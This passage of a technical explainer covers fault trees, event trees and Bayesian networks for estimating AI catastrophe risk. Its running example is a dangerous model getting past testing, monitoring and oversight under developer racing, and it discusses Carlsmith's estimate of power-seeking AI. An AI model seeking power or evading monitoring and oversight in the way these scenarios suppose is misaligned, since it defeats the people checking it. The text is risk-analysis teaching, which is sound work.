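Here C₁ to C₈ are the probabilities of the eight cut sets. The result, 0.048, is hardly better, because the formula treats the cut sets as independent when seven of them depend on the same race. Jahanian gives a tighter bound that first factors out any event found in every cut set. This would work very well for racing if all eight cut sets contained it, but one doesn't.

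The standard exact formula adds the probabilities of the individual cut sets, subtracts those of all the pairs, adds those of all the triples, and so on. For eight cut sets it has 255 terms. It is much easier to solve the tree once with racing true and once with racing false, and weight each result by the probability of that case.

### Conditions that raise some risks and lower others

So far racing has only made failures more likely. Suppose instead that a visible race alarms governments, and they give the outside body more staff. Testing and monitoring behave as before, but oversight fails with probability 0.1 under racing and 0.5 without it. The formula for c gives (0.1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.8, which is not a probability.

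AND and OR gates alone cannot let racing reduce the chance of a failure, because in a tree built only from them, making another basic event occur can cause the top event but never prevent it. The tree also needs a NOT gate, whose output is true when its input is false. Oversight then fails if it fails ordinarily (probability 0.1) OR if racing does NOT occur AND the outside body is understaffed (probability 4/9).

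Barrett and Baum discuss one such condition, the enhancement of human abilities, for example by connecting brains to computers. Enhancement might help people keep up with AI and prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage, but the enhanced humans might also create an unsafe superintelligence themselves.

Engineers have long argued about NOT gates. Jahanian reports that the original method had none, and describes the main objection, which is that a design may be flawed if a component's success helps to cause an accident. He adds that a NOT gate sometimes only filters out circumstances in which a failure doesn't matter. His example is a monitor that keeps a gas turbine from running too fast. The monitor's failure may kill people if the turbine is running, but may cause only a minor delay if the turbine is idle. The objection is weak for background conditions in any case, because "no racing"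 is a state of the world, not a component's success.

NOT gates cause practical difficulties, however. Engineers call a tree non-coherent if the occurrence of some basic event can make the top event less likely, and many of their usual methods assume that this never happens. One common shortcut is to treat the output of every NOT gate as certain. This works when the negated event is a rare failure, since a valve that fails one time in a thousand is nearly always working. Racing isn't rare. The correct answer for the modified example is 0.3 × 0.025 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.011, and the shortcuts do as follows:

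| Treatment of "no racing" | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|
| Correct negation of racing | 0.011 |
| Removed from the cut sets after the program has found them | 0.012 |
| Entered as a separate basic event with probability 0.7 | 0.031 |
| Assumed certain before the program solves the tree | 0.041 |

The last of these is nearly four times too high because it makes oversight fail half the time whether or not developers are racing. Entering "no racing" as a separate event avoids the NOT gate, but the program then treats "racing" and "no racing" as independent, so it allows both to occur at once.

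The cut sets change too. Of the eight combinations of failures, three now require both racing and no racing, so the program discards them. One of the remaining five contains "no racing", although a cut set should list only things that occur. For a non-coherent tree, the complete list consists of prime implicants, the smallest combinations of occurrences and non-occurrences that cause the top event.

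Jahanian illustrates prime implicants with a gas leak. If the shut-off valve fails to close, the gas can explode when it meets an ignition source. If the valve does close, pressure builds up behind it, and the pipe can burst and explode if a relief valve also fails. So a leak, a failed relief valve and an active ignition source are enough for an explosion whether or not the shut-off valve closes. A program that finds only ordinary cut sets won't list this combination, and Russell and colleagues say that IRRAS does not calculate prime implicants. Jahanian considers the combination unrealistic as an accident scenario. But if racing took the place of the valve, such a combination could be the most useful entry on the list, because it would identify a catastrophe that neither starting nor stopping a race would prevent.

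The usual bounds also become unreliable. Russell and colleagues warn that the minimal cut set upper bound can be far too high for trees with NOT gates. In Jahanian's example it is slightly too low. With every failure probability set at 0.05, the exact answer is 0.002500 and the upper bound is 0.002499. The two cut sets can't both occur, so the formula subtracts an overlap that doesn't exist. Beeson (2010) found that most measures of how much each event matters also give inaccurate and misleading results for non-coherent trees.

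An analyst can avoid most of this by drawing the safeguards twice, once under an inhibit gate for racing and once under an inhibit gate for its absence. Each half has its own failure probabilities, so racing can raise or lower them. Since the two halves can't both occur, adding their results gives exactly 0.011. But the tree doubles in size with every condition the analyst treats this way.

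## Conditioning branches in event trees

A conditioning branch is a fork at the start of an event tree, before any safeguard, that splits the tree on a background condition such as racing. Every later fork then falls on the side with racing or the side without it, so the analyst can give the same safeguard a different probability on each side.

In the running example, the tree starts from the dangerous model and forks into racing (0.3) and no racing (0.7). Each side then forks on testing, monitoring and oversight in turn. Four yes-or-no questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, eight on each side.

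Half of these can go. Once one safeguard works, the later questions can't change the ending, so the analyst can stop the path there. Eight paths remain:

| Racing? | What happens | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Testing works | Safe | 0.1500 |
| Yes | Testing fails, monitoring works | Safe | 0.0750 |
| Yes | Testing and monitoring fail, oversight works | Safe | 0.0375 |
| Yes | All three fail | Catastrophe | 0.0375 |
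| No | Testing works | Safe | 0.6300 |
| No | Testing fails, monitoring works | Safe | 0.0630 |
| No | Testing and monitoring fail, oversight works | Safe | 0.0063 |
| No | All three fail | Catastrophe | 0.0007 |

The two catastrophe rows add up to 0.0382, which matches the correct fault tree. The analyst writes 0.5 on one side and 0.1 on the other, so the event tree needs no "cut short" events with a probability of 4/9. It doesn't need a NOT gate either. If racing made oversight better, the analyst would swap the two numbers for oversight, and the total would be 0.011, as before.

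### How nuclear engineers handle a shared power supply

Nuclear engineers met this problem long ago because many safety systems in a plant depend on the same electricity and cooling water. The standard treatment is in the *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983), a guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The guide warns that overlooking such dependencies can make a risk estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

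One of its examples has two safety systems that share the components A and F:

- System 1 fails if (A AND B) OR C OR (D AND E) OR F fail.
- System 2 fails if A OR F OR G fail.

The first solution is an **event tree with boundary conditions**. The analyst puts forks for A and F at the start of the tree, then solves each system's fault tree separately for each path, with A and F as house events. On a path where A has failed and F works, the minimal cut sets of system 1 are {B}, {C} and {D, E}. Where A and F both work, only {C} and {D, E} remain, because B's failure alone does not make system 1 fail. System 1 therefore has a different failure probability on different paths, just as testing has a different failure probability with and without racing. Engineers call these branch probabilities split fractions. A split fraction is the share of cases reaching a fork that take a particular branch,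 given everything that happened earlier on the path.

The second solution is **fault-tree linking**, which *SAPHIRE Basics* (Smith, Knudsen and colleagues, 2009) defines as combining the fault trees with the successes and failures in the event tree to get one logical expression for each path. The event tree can stay small because the shared components remain inside the fault trees. For the path on which system 1 fails and system 2 works, the program can work out that A and F must both be working, and it finds the cut sets {C} and {D, E} without a fork for A or F.

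Linking programs can also set switches for each path, as SAPHIRE does with flag sets. *Linking of Event Trees via Analysis Results* (Bäckström, Gamble and colleagues, 2016) describes another such program, RiskSpectrum, in which an analyst can attach a set of boundary conditions to any node of an event tree, and every later node on that path inherits it. A racing fork could work this way, with "racing true" set on one branch and "racing false" on the other.

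The NRC guide states that the two methods give identical results if analysts apply them properly. Their supporters still disagree, and Nusbaumer and Rauzy (2013), in *Fault tree linking versus event tree linking approaches*, describe the debate as extensive and even emotional. Epstein and Wakefield (2011), in *What's Wrong with the Fault-Tree Linking Approach for Complex PRA Models?*, say the choice depends mostly on history or economics, such as which method the first analysts at a plant happened to use.

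For a background condition such as racing, a boundary-condition tree is a more natural model than linked fault trees, even though most PRA software uses linking. Linking is good at finding shared components, but racing makes failures more likely without disabling anything outright. *Modeling Plant and System Response*, a set of NRC training slides, notes that linked fault trees need special basic events or later corrections for dependencies that aren't a matter of logic, whereas boundary-condition trees focus on conditional probabilities from the start.

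The drawback is that the analyst has to find the dependencies. If someone enters 0.1 for oversight on both branches because they never considered that a race might affect the outside body, no program will flag the omission.

### The same answer without a fork

An event tree with no racing fork can still give the right answer. Consider 10,000 worlds that contain the dangerous model:

- Testing fails in 2,200 of them, 1,500 with racing and 700 without.
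- Monitoring then fails as well in half of the 1,500 and a tenth of the 700, which makes 820.
- Oversight then fails too in half of the remaining 750 racing worlds and a tenth of the remaining 70 others, which makes 382.

The three branch probabilities are therefore 2,200/10,000 = 0.22, then 820/2,200 = 0.373, then 382/820 = 0.466:

P(catastrophe) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(O | T and M) = 0.22 × 0.373 × 0.466 = 0.0382

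The failure probabilities rise because each failure makes it more likely that this is a racing world. Racing worlds make up 30% of all worlds, 68% of those where testing has failed, and 91% of those where both testing and monitoring have failed. An analyst who instead enters the overall failure rate of 0.22 at every fork gets 0.0106, the same wrong answer the fault tree produced when racing was entered as three separate events.

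The fork makes the numbers easier for people to judge, though the total can be correct without it. An expert on outside oversight might have a view on how often it fails when companies are in a hurry, and how often when they aren't. Without the fork, the expert has to estimate how often oversight fails given that testing and monitoring have already failed for unstated reasons, and almost nobody has a view on that. To arrive at 0.466, the expert would have to work out how likely each state of the industry is given those two failures, and then average over the states.

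The unforked numbers are also easy to misread. Oversight looks like the weakest safeguard, at 0.466, only because it comes last. If the analyst put oversight first, its number would be 0.22 and testing's would be 0.466. The three numbers also don't show that ending the race would cut the risk to 0.001.

### Two AI forecasts built as chains

Two well-known arguments about AI multiply a series of conditional probabilities without branching on background conditions. Both predate the AI systems of 2026 and neither is a current forecast, but they show how such chains work.

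Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the first in 2021. It concerns the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth, by 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, from 2023, still used his premises as a reference point: *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its own claims to them. Carlsmith's original probabilities were:

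| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% |
| Building it safely is much harder than building unsafe versions that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
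| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith stressed that the numbers were rough, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, and he wrote that accepting the second and third premises raised his probability for the fourth a lot. His chain is therefore closer in form to one with probabilities of 0.22, 0.373 and 0.466 than to one that uses 0.22 three times. But it has no separate premise for competition between developers. He cites competition in support of the third premise, because it can make developers willing to deploy systems they know may be unsafe, and again under the fourth, where he expects careful developers to feel pressure to keep up with careless ones. A reader who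 thinks the race will end can't tell how far to lower the 40% for the third premise or the 65% for the fourth.

The second premise, on incentives, comes closer to a conditioning branch. Carlsmith also gave a shorter version of the argument without that premise, and there he lowered the third premise from 40% to 35%, because he was no longer assuming strong incentives. From these figures we can work out the number he never stated, the probability x of the third premise if incentives are weak:

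0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35, so x = 0.15

Carlsmith's numbers imply a fork with 0.40 on the strong-incentive branch and 0.15 on the weak-incentive branch. The 0.15 is very rough, since changing the 35% by one percentage point changes it by five. The six-premise chain omits the weak-incentive branch, and Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises gave only a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. If the rest of the shorter argument applies equally to both branches, the missing branch adds about 0.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

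The second forecast covers background conditions much more fully. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put that chance at between about 10% and 45%.

Five of the ten are technical steps, such as finding the algorithms (60%) and getting running costs below $25 an hour (16%). The other five are events that could derail progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding derailment at 70% for regulation, 90% for delays caused by AI, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for economic depression.

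They warn against using unconditional probabilities, and their treatment of regulation and war shows why. Governments are more likely to act if computers can think and talk and are getting cheaper, and a country that sees a rival develop such AI may be more likely to start a war. Both risks are therefore higher if the technical steps have succeeded than they are unconditionally. Conditioning on those steps makes the forecast event less likely, whereas in the running example conditioning made a bad outcome more likely.

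It is harder to tell whether the probabilities of the derailments are properly conditional on one another. The reasons given for the 70% chance of avoiding war mention that AI has arrived, but not that regulation has been avoided. If the same international tensions tend to produce both war and heavy regulation, a world that avoids one is more likely to avoid the other. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives a 0.49 chance of avoiding both, but the chance could be as high as 0.7 if the two always occurred together. A first fork on international tension would show readers which assumption the forecast makes.

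Using 0.7 instead of 0.49 would only raise the total from 0.4% to just under 0.6%, though. Even with every derailment removed, the five technical steps give only about 1%, so people who find the forecast far too low are mostly disagreeing with its technical steps.

### Do long chains understate probability?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error behind many such answers the multiple-stage fallacy. In his main example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided the contest for the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and so gave Donald Trump a low chance of winning.

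Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main point, that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Yudkowsky suggests that Silver probably judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win for months. In the running example, an expert makes this mistake by staying near 0.22. An expert who goes only halfway to the correct values, using 0.22, 0.30 and 0.34, gets 0.022, a little over half the true figure.

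A second problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implies about 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. Such numbers can sound overconfident, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% can get any event down to 11% by dividing it into ten stages. A third problem, according to Yudkowsky, is that some of the listed stages may not be necessary.

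Defenders of chains reply that the multiplication is valid. One contributor to *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. On this view, the errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, and an analyst can avoid both. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and Kaufman answered in *The multiple stage fallacy* that his probabilities were already conditional. Carlsmith raised the same worries about his own argument, but pointed out that a forecast with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. His three-premise version also came to about 5%, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises.

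The defenders' correct point about the formula doesn't answer Yudkowsky's first point, which is about the people supplying the numbers. Someone can write "given the earlier stages" beside a probability without having imagined those stages thoroughly enough. A conditioning branch helps by doing part of the updating for them. With a racing fork, nobody has to infer from two failed safeguards that the industry is probably in a hurry, because the tree already has separate branches for racing and not racing. The problem remains for any shared condition that has no fork.

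The same carelessness can also make a risk look too high. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character objects to an argument that treats 24 things that could go wrong with AI as independent. Even if each has only a 0.4% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 9% if they are independent, but could be as low as 0.4% if they share a cause.

### Where to put the fork

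The order of forks doesn't affect a correct total, but it affects how hard the numbers are to estimate. If an analyst put testing before racing, the first fork would use the average probability that testing fails, 0.22, and the second would use the probability of racing given that testing had failed, 0.68. The total would still be 0.0382, but few people could estimate the 0.68 directly, so a condition should normally come before everything it affects.

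Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention this problem in a footnote. They put chip production before war to group the derailments at the end, but say it might make more sense to estimate chip production given that no derailment occurs. They expect an invasion of Taiwan to shut down most of the world's AI chip production. If war came first in the tree, a forecaster could estimate production in peacetime. Their order instead requires the forecaster to average over peace and war when estimating production, then judge how likely war is given that the chips were made.

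Some forks belong only on certain paths. The NRC guide marks a branch "not needed" if an earlier success makes a system unnecessary, and "impossible" if an earlier failure means the system can't work. In the slides' small plant, a loss of electric power leads to early core damage with no further forks. Racing could have a similar effect if hurried developers always refused to let the outside body in. Oversight would then be certain to fail on the racing side and need no fork there, and the total would rise to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.0007 = 0.0757. Forks can also have more than two branches, so an analyst could divide racing into none, moderate and intense.

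### Keeping the tree small

As with house events, every added two-way condition doubles the work. Ten conditions and three safeguards give 8,192 paths before cutting.

The NRC guide's main remedy is to group combinations that have the same effect. In one example, a support-system tree covering electricity and cooling water has 16 paths, but these affect the main safety systems in only four ways: the plant loses nothing, one half of every system, the other half, or everything. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the paths in each group and solves the main tree four times instead of 16. Similarly, racing, weak regulation and public indifference can combine in eight ways. If their effect on the safeguards depends only on how many of the three are present, four groups are enough.

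The guide also allows pessimistic simplifications. For example, an analyst might remove a fork by assuming that regulation is always weak. This overstates the risk, provided that weak regulation only makes the safeguards worse. The analyst has to put the fork back only if the resulting risk is unacceptable.

In large studies, analysts also divide a long tree into shorter ones, and the condition can be lost where the trees connect. Bäckström and colleagues describe a fast method in which the program solves the first tree once, saves the results and uses them to start the second. The saved results don't include the boundary conditions, so an event set to false in the second tree can still appear in the final list. Bäckström and colleagues therefore set out restrictions on when analysts can safely use the method.

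Suppose one team analyses testing and another analyses monitoring and oversight. The first team reports only that a flawed model gets through testing with probability 0.22. The second team includes a racing fork but resets the probability of a race to 0.3, and finds that monitoring and oversight both fail with probability 0.082. Multiplying the two results gives 0.018, less than half the correct answer, even though each team's figure is right. The first team should have reported a probability of 0.15 that there is a race and a flawed model gets through testing, and a probability of 0.07 that there is no race and a flawed model gets through.

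Nuclear analysts group accident paths that the next stage of the analysis can treat in the same way, and call each group a plant damage state. Duflot, Rahni and colleagues (2014), in *A new interfacing approach between level 1 and level 2 PSA*, list 36 variables that define these groups for one type of French reactor. Under their old method, adding or removing a single variable meant changing all the connecting paths by hand, so they automated the work.

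A chain event graph draws the whole tree more compactly by merging forks that have the same questions and probabilities from that point on. In the full 16-path tree, monitoring has two forks on the racing side, one after testing works and one after it fails. Both have a failure probability of 0.5 and lead to the same question about oversight, so they become one. Merging every such group reduces the tree from 15 forks to seven, one for racing and one for each safeguard on each side. Without the racing fork, the graph would need six, because the probabilities for monitoring and most of those for oversight would depend on what had failed earlier. The graph keeps all 16 paths, but they share forks, so a reader has to follow a whole path to see whether all three safeguards failed.

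## Parent nodes in Bayesian networks

An event tree repeats the question about monitoring on every path that reaches it. A Bayesian network has one node for monitoring, one for racing, and an arrow from racing to monitoring, which makes racing a parent node. In the running example, racing has three children: the failures of testing, monitoring and oversight.

A network's formula multiplies one probability per node, each conditional on that node's parents. For the running example, this gives:

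P(R, T, M, O) = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(M | R) × P(O | R)

Racing has no parents, so it needs only its own probability of 0.3. Each safeguard needs a conditional probability table with one row for each state of racing. Side by side, the three tables are:

| Racing? | P(testing fails) | P(monitoring fails) | P(oversight fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The absence of arrows between the safeguards represents the assumption that their failures are independent once the state of the race is known. This assumption also reduces the number of probabilities an analyst needs from 15 to seven. Without it, the analyst would need a probability for each of the 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no variables except the last, which follows from the others.

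Catastrophe is a fifth node, with the three safeguards as its parents. Its table has eight rows, with a 1 in the row where all three fail and a 0 in the others. Only two combinations of states lead to catastrophe, one with racing (probability 0.0375) and one without (0.0007), so the total is again 0.0382.

### Updating on evidence

The analyst can also enter an observation at any node and recalculate all the others. Suppose that testing has failed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of racing rises from 0.30 to 0.68, and the probability that monitoring will fail rises from 0.22 to 0.37:

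P(R | T) = P(R) × P(T | R) / P(T) = 0.15 / 0.22 = 0.68

P(M | T) = 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.37

The event tree without a racing fork needed the same 0.37, and we had to count imaginary worlds to get it. Network software does the calculation for whatever evidence the analyst enters:

| Evidence | P(racing) | P(monitoring fails) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.038 |
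| Testing worked | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Testing failed | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.174 |
| Testing failed, monitoring worked | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing and monitoring failed | 0.91 | 1 | 0.466 |
| Developers are racing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Developers are racing and testing failed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The failed test is evidence of racing, which makes monitoring worse, but the test result does not itself cause monitoring to fail. The last two rows have the same figure for monitoring because, once the analyst knows that developers are racing, the failed test adds no information about monitoring. These conclusions come from observing a failure and would not hold if someone had sabotaged the test.

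Using odds makes such updates quick to do by hand. The odds of racing start at 3 to 7. Each failed safeguard multiplies them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each working safeguard multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so one failure is stronger evidence for a race than one success is against it.

Multiplying odds has no effect on a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If an analyst is 99% sure that developers are racing and then sees all three safeguards work, the probability falls to 94%, but if the analyst starts at 100%, it stays there. In a network, a house event set to true is a parent node with probability 1, so no evidence can lower that probability.

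Updating also demands better numbers than forecasting does. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, first presented in 1987, describes a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root damage in apple trees. Henrion shows that errors shrink when an analyst reasons along the arrows:

change in P(effect) = change in P(cause) × [P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)]

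The difference in square brackets cannot be larger than 1, so the error in the probability of the effect cannot be larger than the error in the probability of the cause. In the running example the difference is 0.124, so misjudging the probability of racing by 0.1 changes the probability of catastrophe by 0.0124.

Errors in the estimated probabilities can grow when inference runs against the arrows, from a child node to its parent. In one of Henrion's examples, the weather makes it 95% likely that cold has damaged trees across a region, but nobody has reported any damage. The expert put the chance of no reports at 0.025 if there was damage and 0.95 if there was none, which lowers the probability of damage to 0.33. If the expert had said 0.1 instead of 0.025, the probability of damage would have been 0.67. Henrion notes that the result is this sensitive because the two pieces of evidence,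 the weather and the lack of reports, conflict.

The running example behaves similarly. If testing without racing really fails 5% of the time instead of 10%, the probability of catastrophe falls by less than 1%, but the probability of a race given a failed test rises from 0.68 to 0.81. Rough numbers may be good enough to estimate the total risk but too rough to infer from a failed test whether there is a race.

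### Turning a fault tree into a network

An analyst who already has a fault tree does not have to start again. Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems*, showed that any fault tree can become a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, first presented in 1999, give the steps:

1. Create a node without parents for each basic event, and give it the event's probability. If the same event appears in several places in the tree, create only one node for it.
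2. Create a node for each gate.
3. Draw an arrow from each input of a gate to the gate's node.
4. Fill in the gate's table with zeros and ones.

For a gate with two inputs, the tables are:

| First input | Second input | P(output) at an AND gate | P(output) at an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 0 | 1 |
| False | True | 0 | 1 |
| False | False | 0 | 0 |

The rule about repeated events in step 1 keeps the analyst from giving each safeguard its own copy of the racing condition, provided they recognise the copies as the same condition.

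An analyst who names some nodes after failures and others after successes can also easily fill in the wrong table, because "true" then means different things at different nodes. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) points out that fault-tree gates act on failures, which can confuse people used to thinking about whether components work. If a service goes down only when two servers both fail, the failures are joined by AND, but the successes are joined by OR, since the service is up if either server is up.

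The correct fault tree for the running example, with an inhibit gate for each safeguard, becomes a network of 14 nodes: one for racing, three for ordinary failures, three for safeguards being cut short, and seven for gates. Most of these are unnecessary. Under racing, the ordinary failure and the "cut short" event together make testing fail with probability 0.5. We can put this 0.5 in the table for testing and delete the nodes that produced it. Doing the same for the other two safeguards leaves the five-node network, in which the 4/9 no longer appears.

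Portinale and Bobbio converted the fault tree of an industrial controller. Three channels process the same signal, a voting device goes with the majority, and two power supplies back each other up. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability that the controller has failed is 0.22. They then entered the failure as evidence and updated the probability that each kind of component was broken:

| Component | Before the evidence | Given that the controller failed |
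|---|---|---|
| Processor | 0.175 | 0.384 |
| Power supply | 0.126 | 0.176 |
| Input unit | 0.106 | 0.172 |
| Output unit | 0.093 | 0.204 |
| Voting device | 0.026 | 0.118 |

Before the controller fails, an input unit is slightly more likely to be broken than an output unit. After it fails, an output unit is more likely to be broken, because the design has more backup on the input side and a broken input unit is less likely to bring the controller down. Fault-tree software could in principle calculate the probabilities after a failure, but Portinale and Bobbio say that it usually reports only the probabilities before one.

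### Partial influences and extra states

When a fault tree is converted to a Bayesian network, its gate tables contain only zeros and ones. The analyst can replace these with probabilities between 0 and 1, and *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes Bayesian networks as a generalisation of fault trees for this reason. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of a third power supply that the controller shares with other systems. This supply is free 30% of the time, so when the controller's own two supplies are down, the controller fails with probability 0.7 instead of 1.

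In another example, a failing power supply sends out too high a voltage, which damages a processor with probability 2/3. If both supplies do this, the probability of damage is 1 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 8/9. A fault tree could represent this using an inhibit gate with 2/3 in the ellipse, just as one with 4/9 does for racing, so Portinale and Bobbio's claim that it cannot is too strong. The network is more convenient, because the analyst needs only an arrow and a table instead of an extra gate for every supply and processor.

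Using fractions makes minimal cut sets meaningless. Under racing, no set of events in the five-node network makes a testing failure certain, so there is no smallest set to list. Portinale and Bobbio suggest instead listing complete explanations, which give the state of every component, in order of probability. For the controller, the eighteenth most probable explanation is that all three processors failed and everything else worked. A list of minimal cut sets would omit this explanation because two failed processors are enough to make the controller fail.

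Nodes can also have more than two states, and for racing this changes the answer. Suppose there is no racing with probability 0.7, moderate racing with probability 0.2 and intense racing with probability 0.1, and that each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. The average failure rate under racing is still 0.5, and each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 0.22. But the probability of catastrophe is now:

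0.7 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0007 + 0.0128 + 0.0343 = 0.0478

This is 25% higher than before, because intense races are rare but cause most of the catastrophes. A yes-or-no node averages them with the moderate ones.

Extra states need definitions, however. Henrion's network distinguished temporary damage to a tree (a 25% loss of fruit this year) from permanent damage (a 60% loss this year and 15% in every later year). "Moderate racing" would need an equally specific definition, such as a number of days between rival releases.

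Building a network can also suggest that a condition is missing. Henrion's expert first thought that winter weather records explained both the damage in a particular orchard and the reports of damage from the region. On reflection, the expert decided the two were still related even when the weather was known. The missing variable was whether cold had actually damaged trees across the region, and adding a node for it solved the problem. In the running example, if an expert thought that a testing failure made a monitoring failure more likely even when a race was known to be under way, something else would have to connect the two failures, perhaps weak regulation or a shortage of people who can evaluate AI.

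### The size of the tables

Adding those two conditions as parents shows why large networks require so many estimates. A yes-or-no node with n yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, just as n house events require 2ⁿ runs. Few experts could estimate how often testing fails when there is racing, strong regulation and a shortage of evaluators, let alone provide the 1,024 such estimates that ten parents would require.

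A noisy-OR table needs far fewer numbers. It treats each condition as a separate possible cause of failure, and adds a "leak" for all the causes that the analyst has not listed. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the probabilities that each condition that is present causes the failure, then:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

A noisy gate with a leak needs n + 1 parameters for n parents, so ten binary parents need 11 instead of the 1,024 in a full conditional probability table. *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) explains the extra parameter by treating the leak as another parent that is always on.

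Suppose that testing fails with probability 0.10 when none of the three conditions holds, 0.50 with racing alone, 0.28 with weak regulation alone and 0.19 with a shortage of evaluators alone. The leak is 0.10. The formula for c from the section on inhibit gates gives 4/9, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three conditions, and the rest of the table follows:

| Racing | Weak regulation | Shortage of evaluators | P(testing fails) | Source |
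|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.10 | Estimated |
| Yes | No | No | 0.50 | Estimated |
| No | Yes | No | 0.28 | Estimated |
| No | No | Yes | 0.19 | Estimated |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.60 | Calculated |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.55 | Calculated |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.35 | Calculated |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.64 | Calculated |

The conversion to c is easy to forget. An expert asked how often testing fails under racing alone will say 0.50, which already includes the leak. Using that figure as c would give a failure probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which counts the ordinary failures twice.

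Henrion compared noisy-OR with a full set of expert estimates. Late growth, which makes apple trees more vulnerable to cold, has three possible causes, and the expert had estimated its probability for all eight combinations of them. Noisy-OR used four of those numbers and gave almost the same table. Two of the causes produced late growth with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 on their own. The expert had estimated 0.9 for the two together, and noisy-OR gave 0.91. A version for causes with several levels cut another table from 18 numbers to five, but its largest error was 0.15, which is not negligible.

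The saving depends on the assumption that causes act separately. *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Faults Belief Networks* (2013) assumes that a disease's chance of producing a symptom does not depend on which other diseases the patient has, and that one disease never cancels a symptom that another has produced. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) concedes that causes probably interact, but treats noisy-OR as a good approximation in medicine.

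Noisy-OR could be a bad approximation for background conditions. Suppose that racing developers cut testing short only where no rule stops them. Testing might then fail with probability 0.15 under racing alone, 0.10 under weak regulation alone and 0.70 under both. Noisy-OR without a leak term would calculate 0.235 for the combination from the first two numbers, which is only about a third of the actual probability. Like a tree of AND and OR gates, noisy-OR cannot represent a condition that makes a failure less likely. In these cases the analyst needs the full conditional probability table, at least for the conditions that interact.

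If testing, monitoring and oversight each have their own leak, the network treats their unlisted causes as independent. It therefore leaves out any unlisted condition that affects all three, just as it leaves out racing as a shared cause when each safeguard has its own copy of the racing node. Portinale and Bobbio avoid this by putting a leak of 0.0001 on the failure of the whole controller, where it can represent an unknown cause that defeats every backup at once.

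### Benchmark scores as shared parents

Murray and colleagues used a Bayesian network for each of their nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The parent nodes are an AI's scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws that companies paid people to find. The state of each node is the hardest task that the AI can complete. An analyst can fix the state if the score is known, or spread the probability over several states if it is not.

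Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the damage per attack and the steps of the attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools generally depend on the Cybench score, and those that involve exploiting flaws in real systems depend on the BountyBench score. Murray and colleagues list as a limitation that neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

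A benchmark score plays the same role here as racing does in the running example. An AI that is better at hacking is more likely to succeed at each of many steps, so uncertainty about its ability makes the steps correlated. Murray and colleagues say conditioning on the scores helps capture these correlations.

They also simplified the links between steps. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they asked experts for the probability that each step succeeds given the benchmark score B and success at the previous step:

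P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

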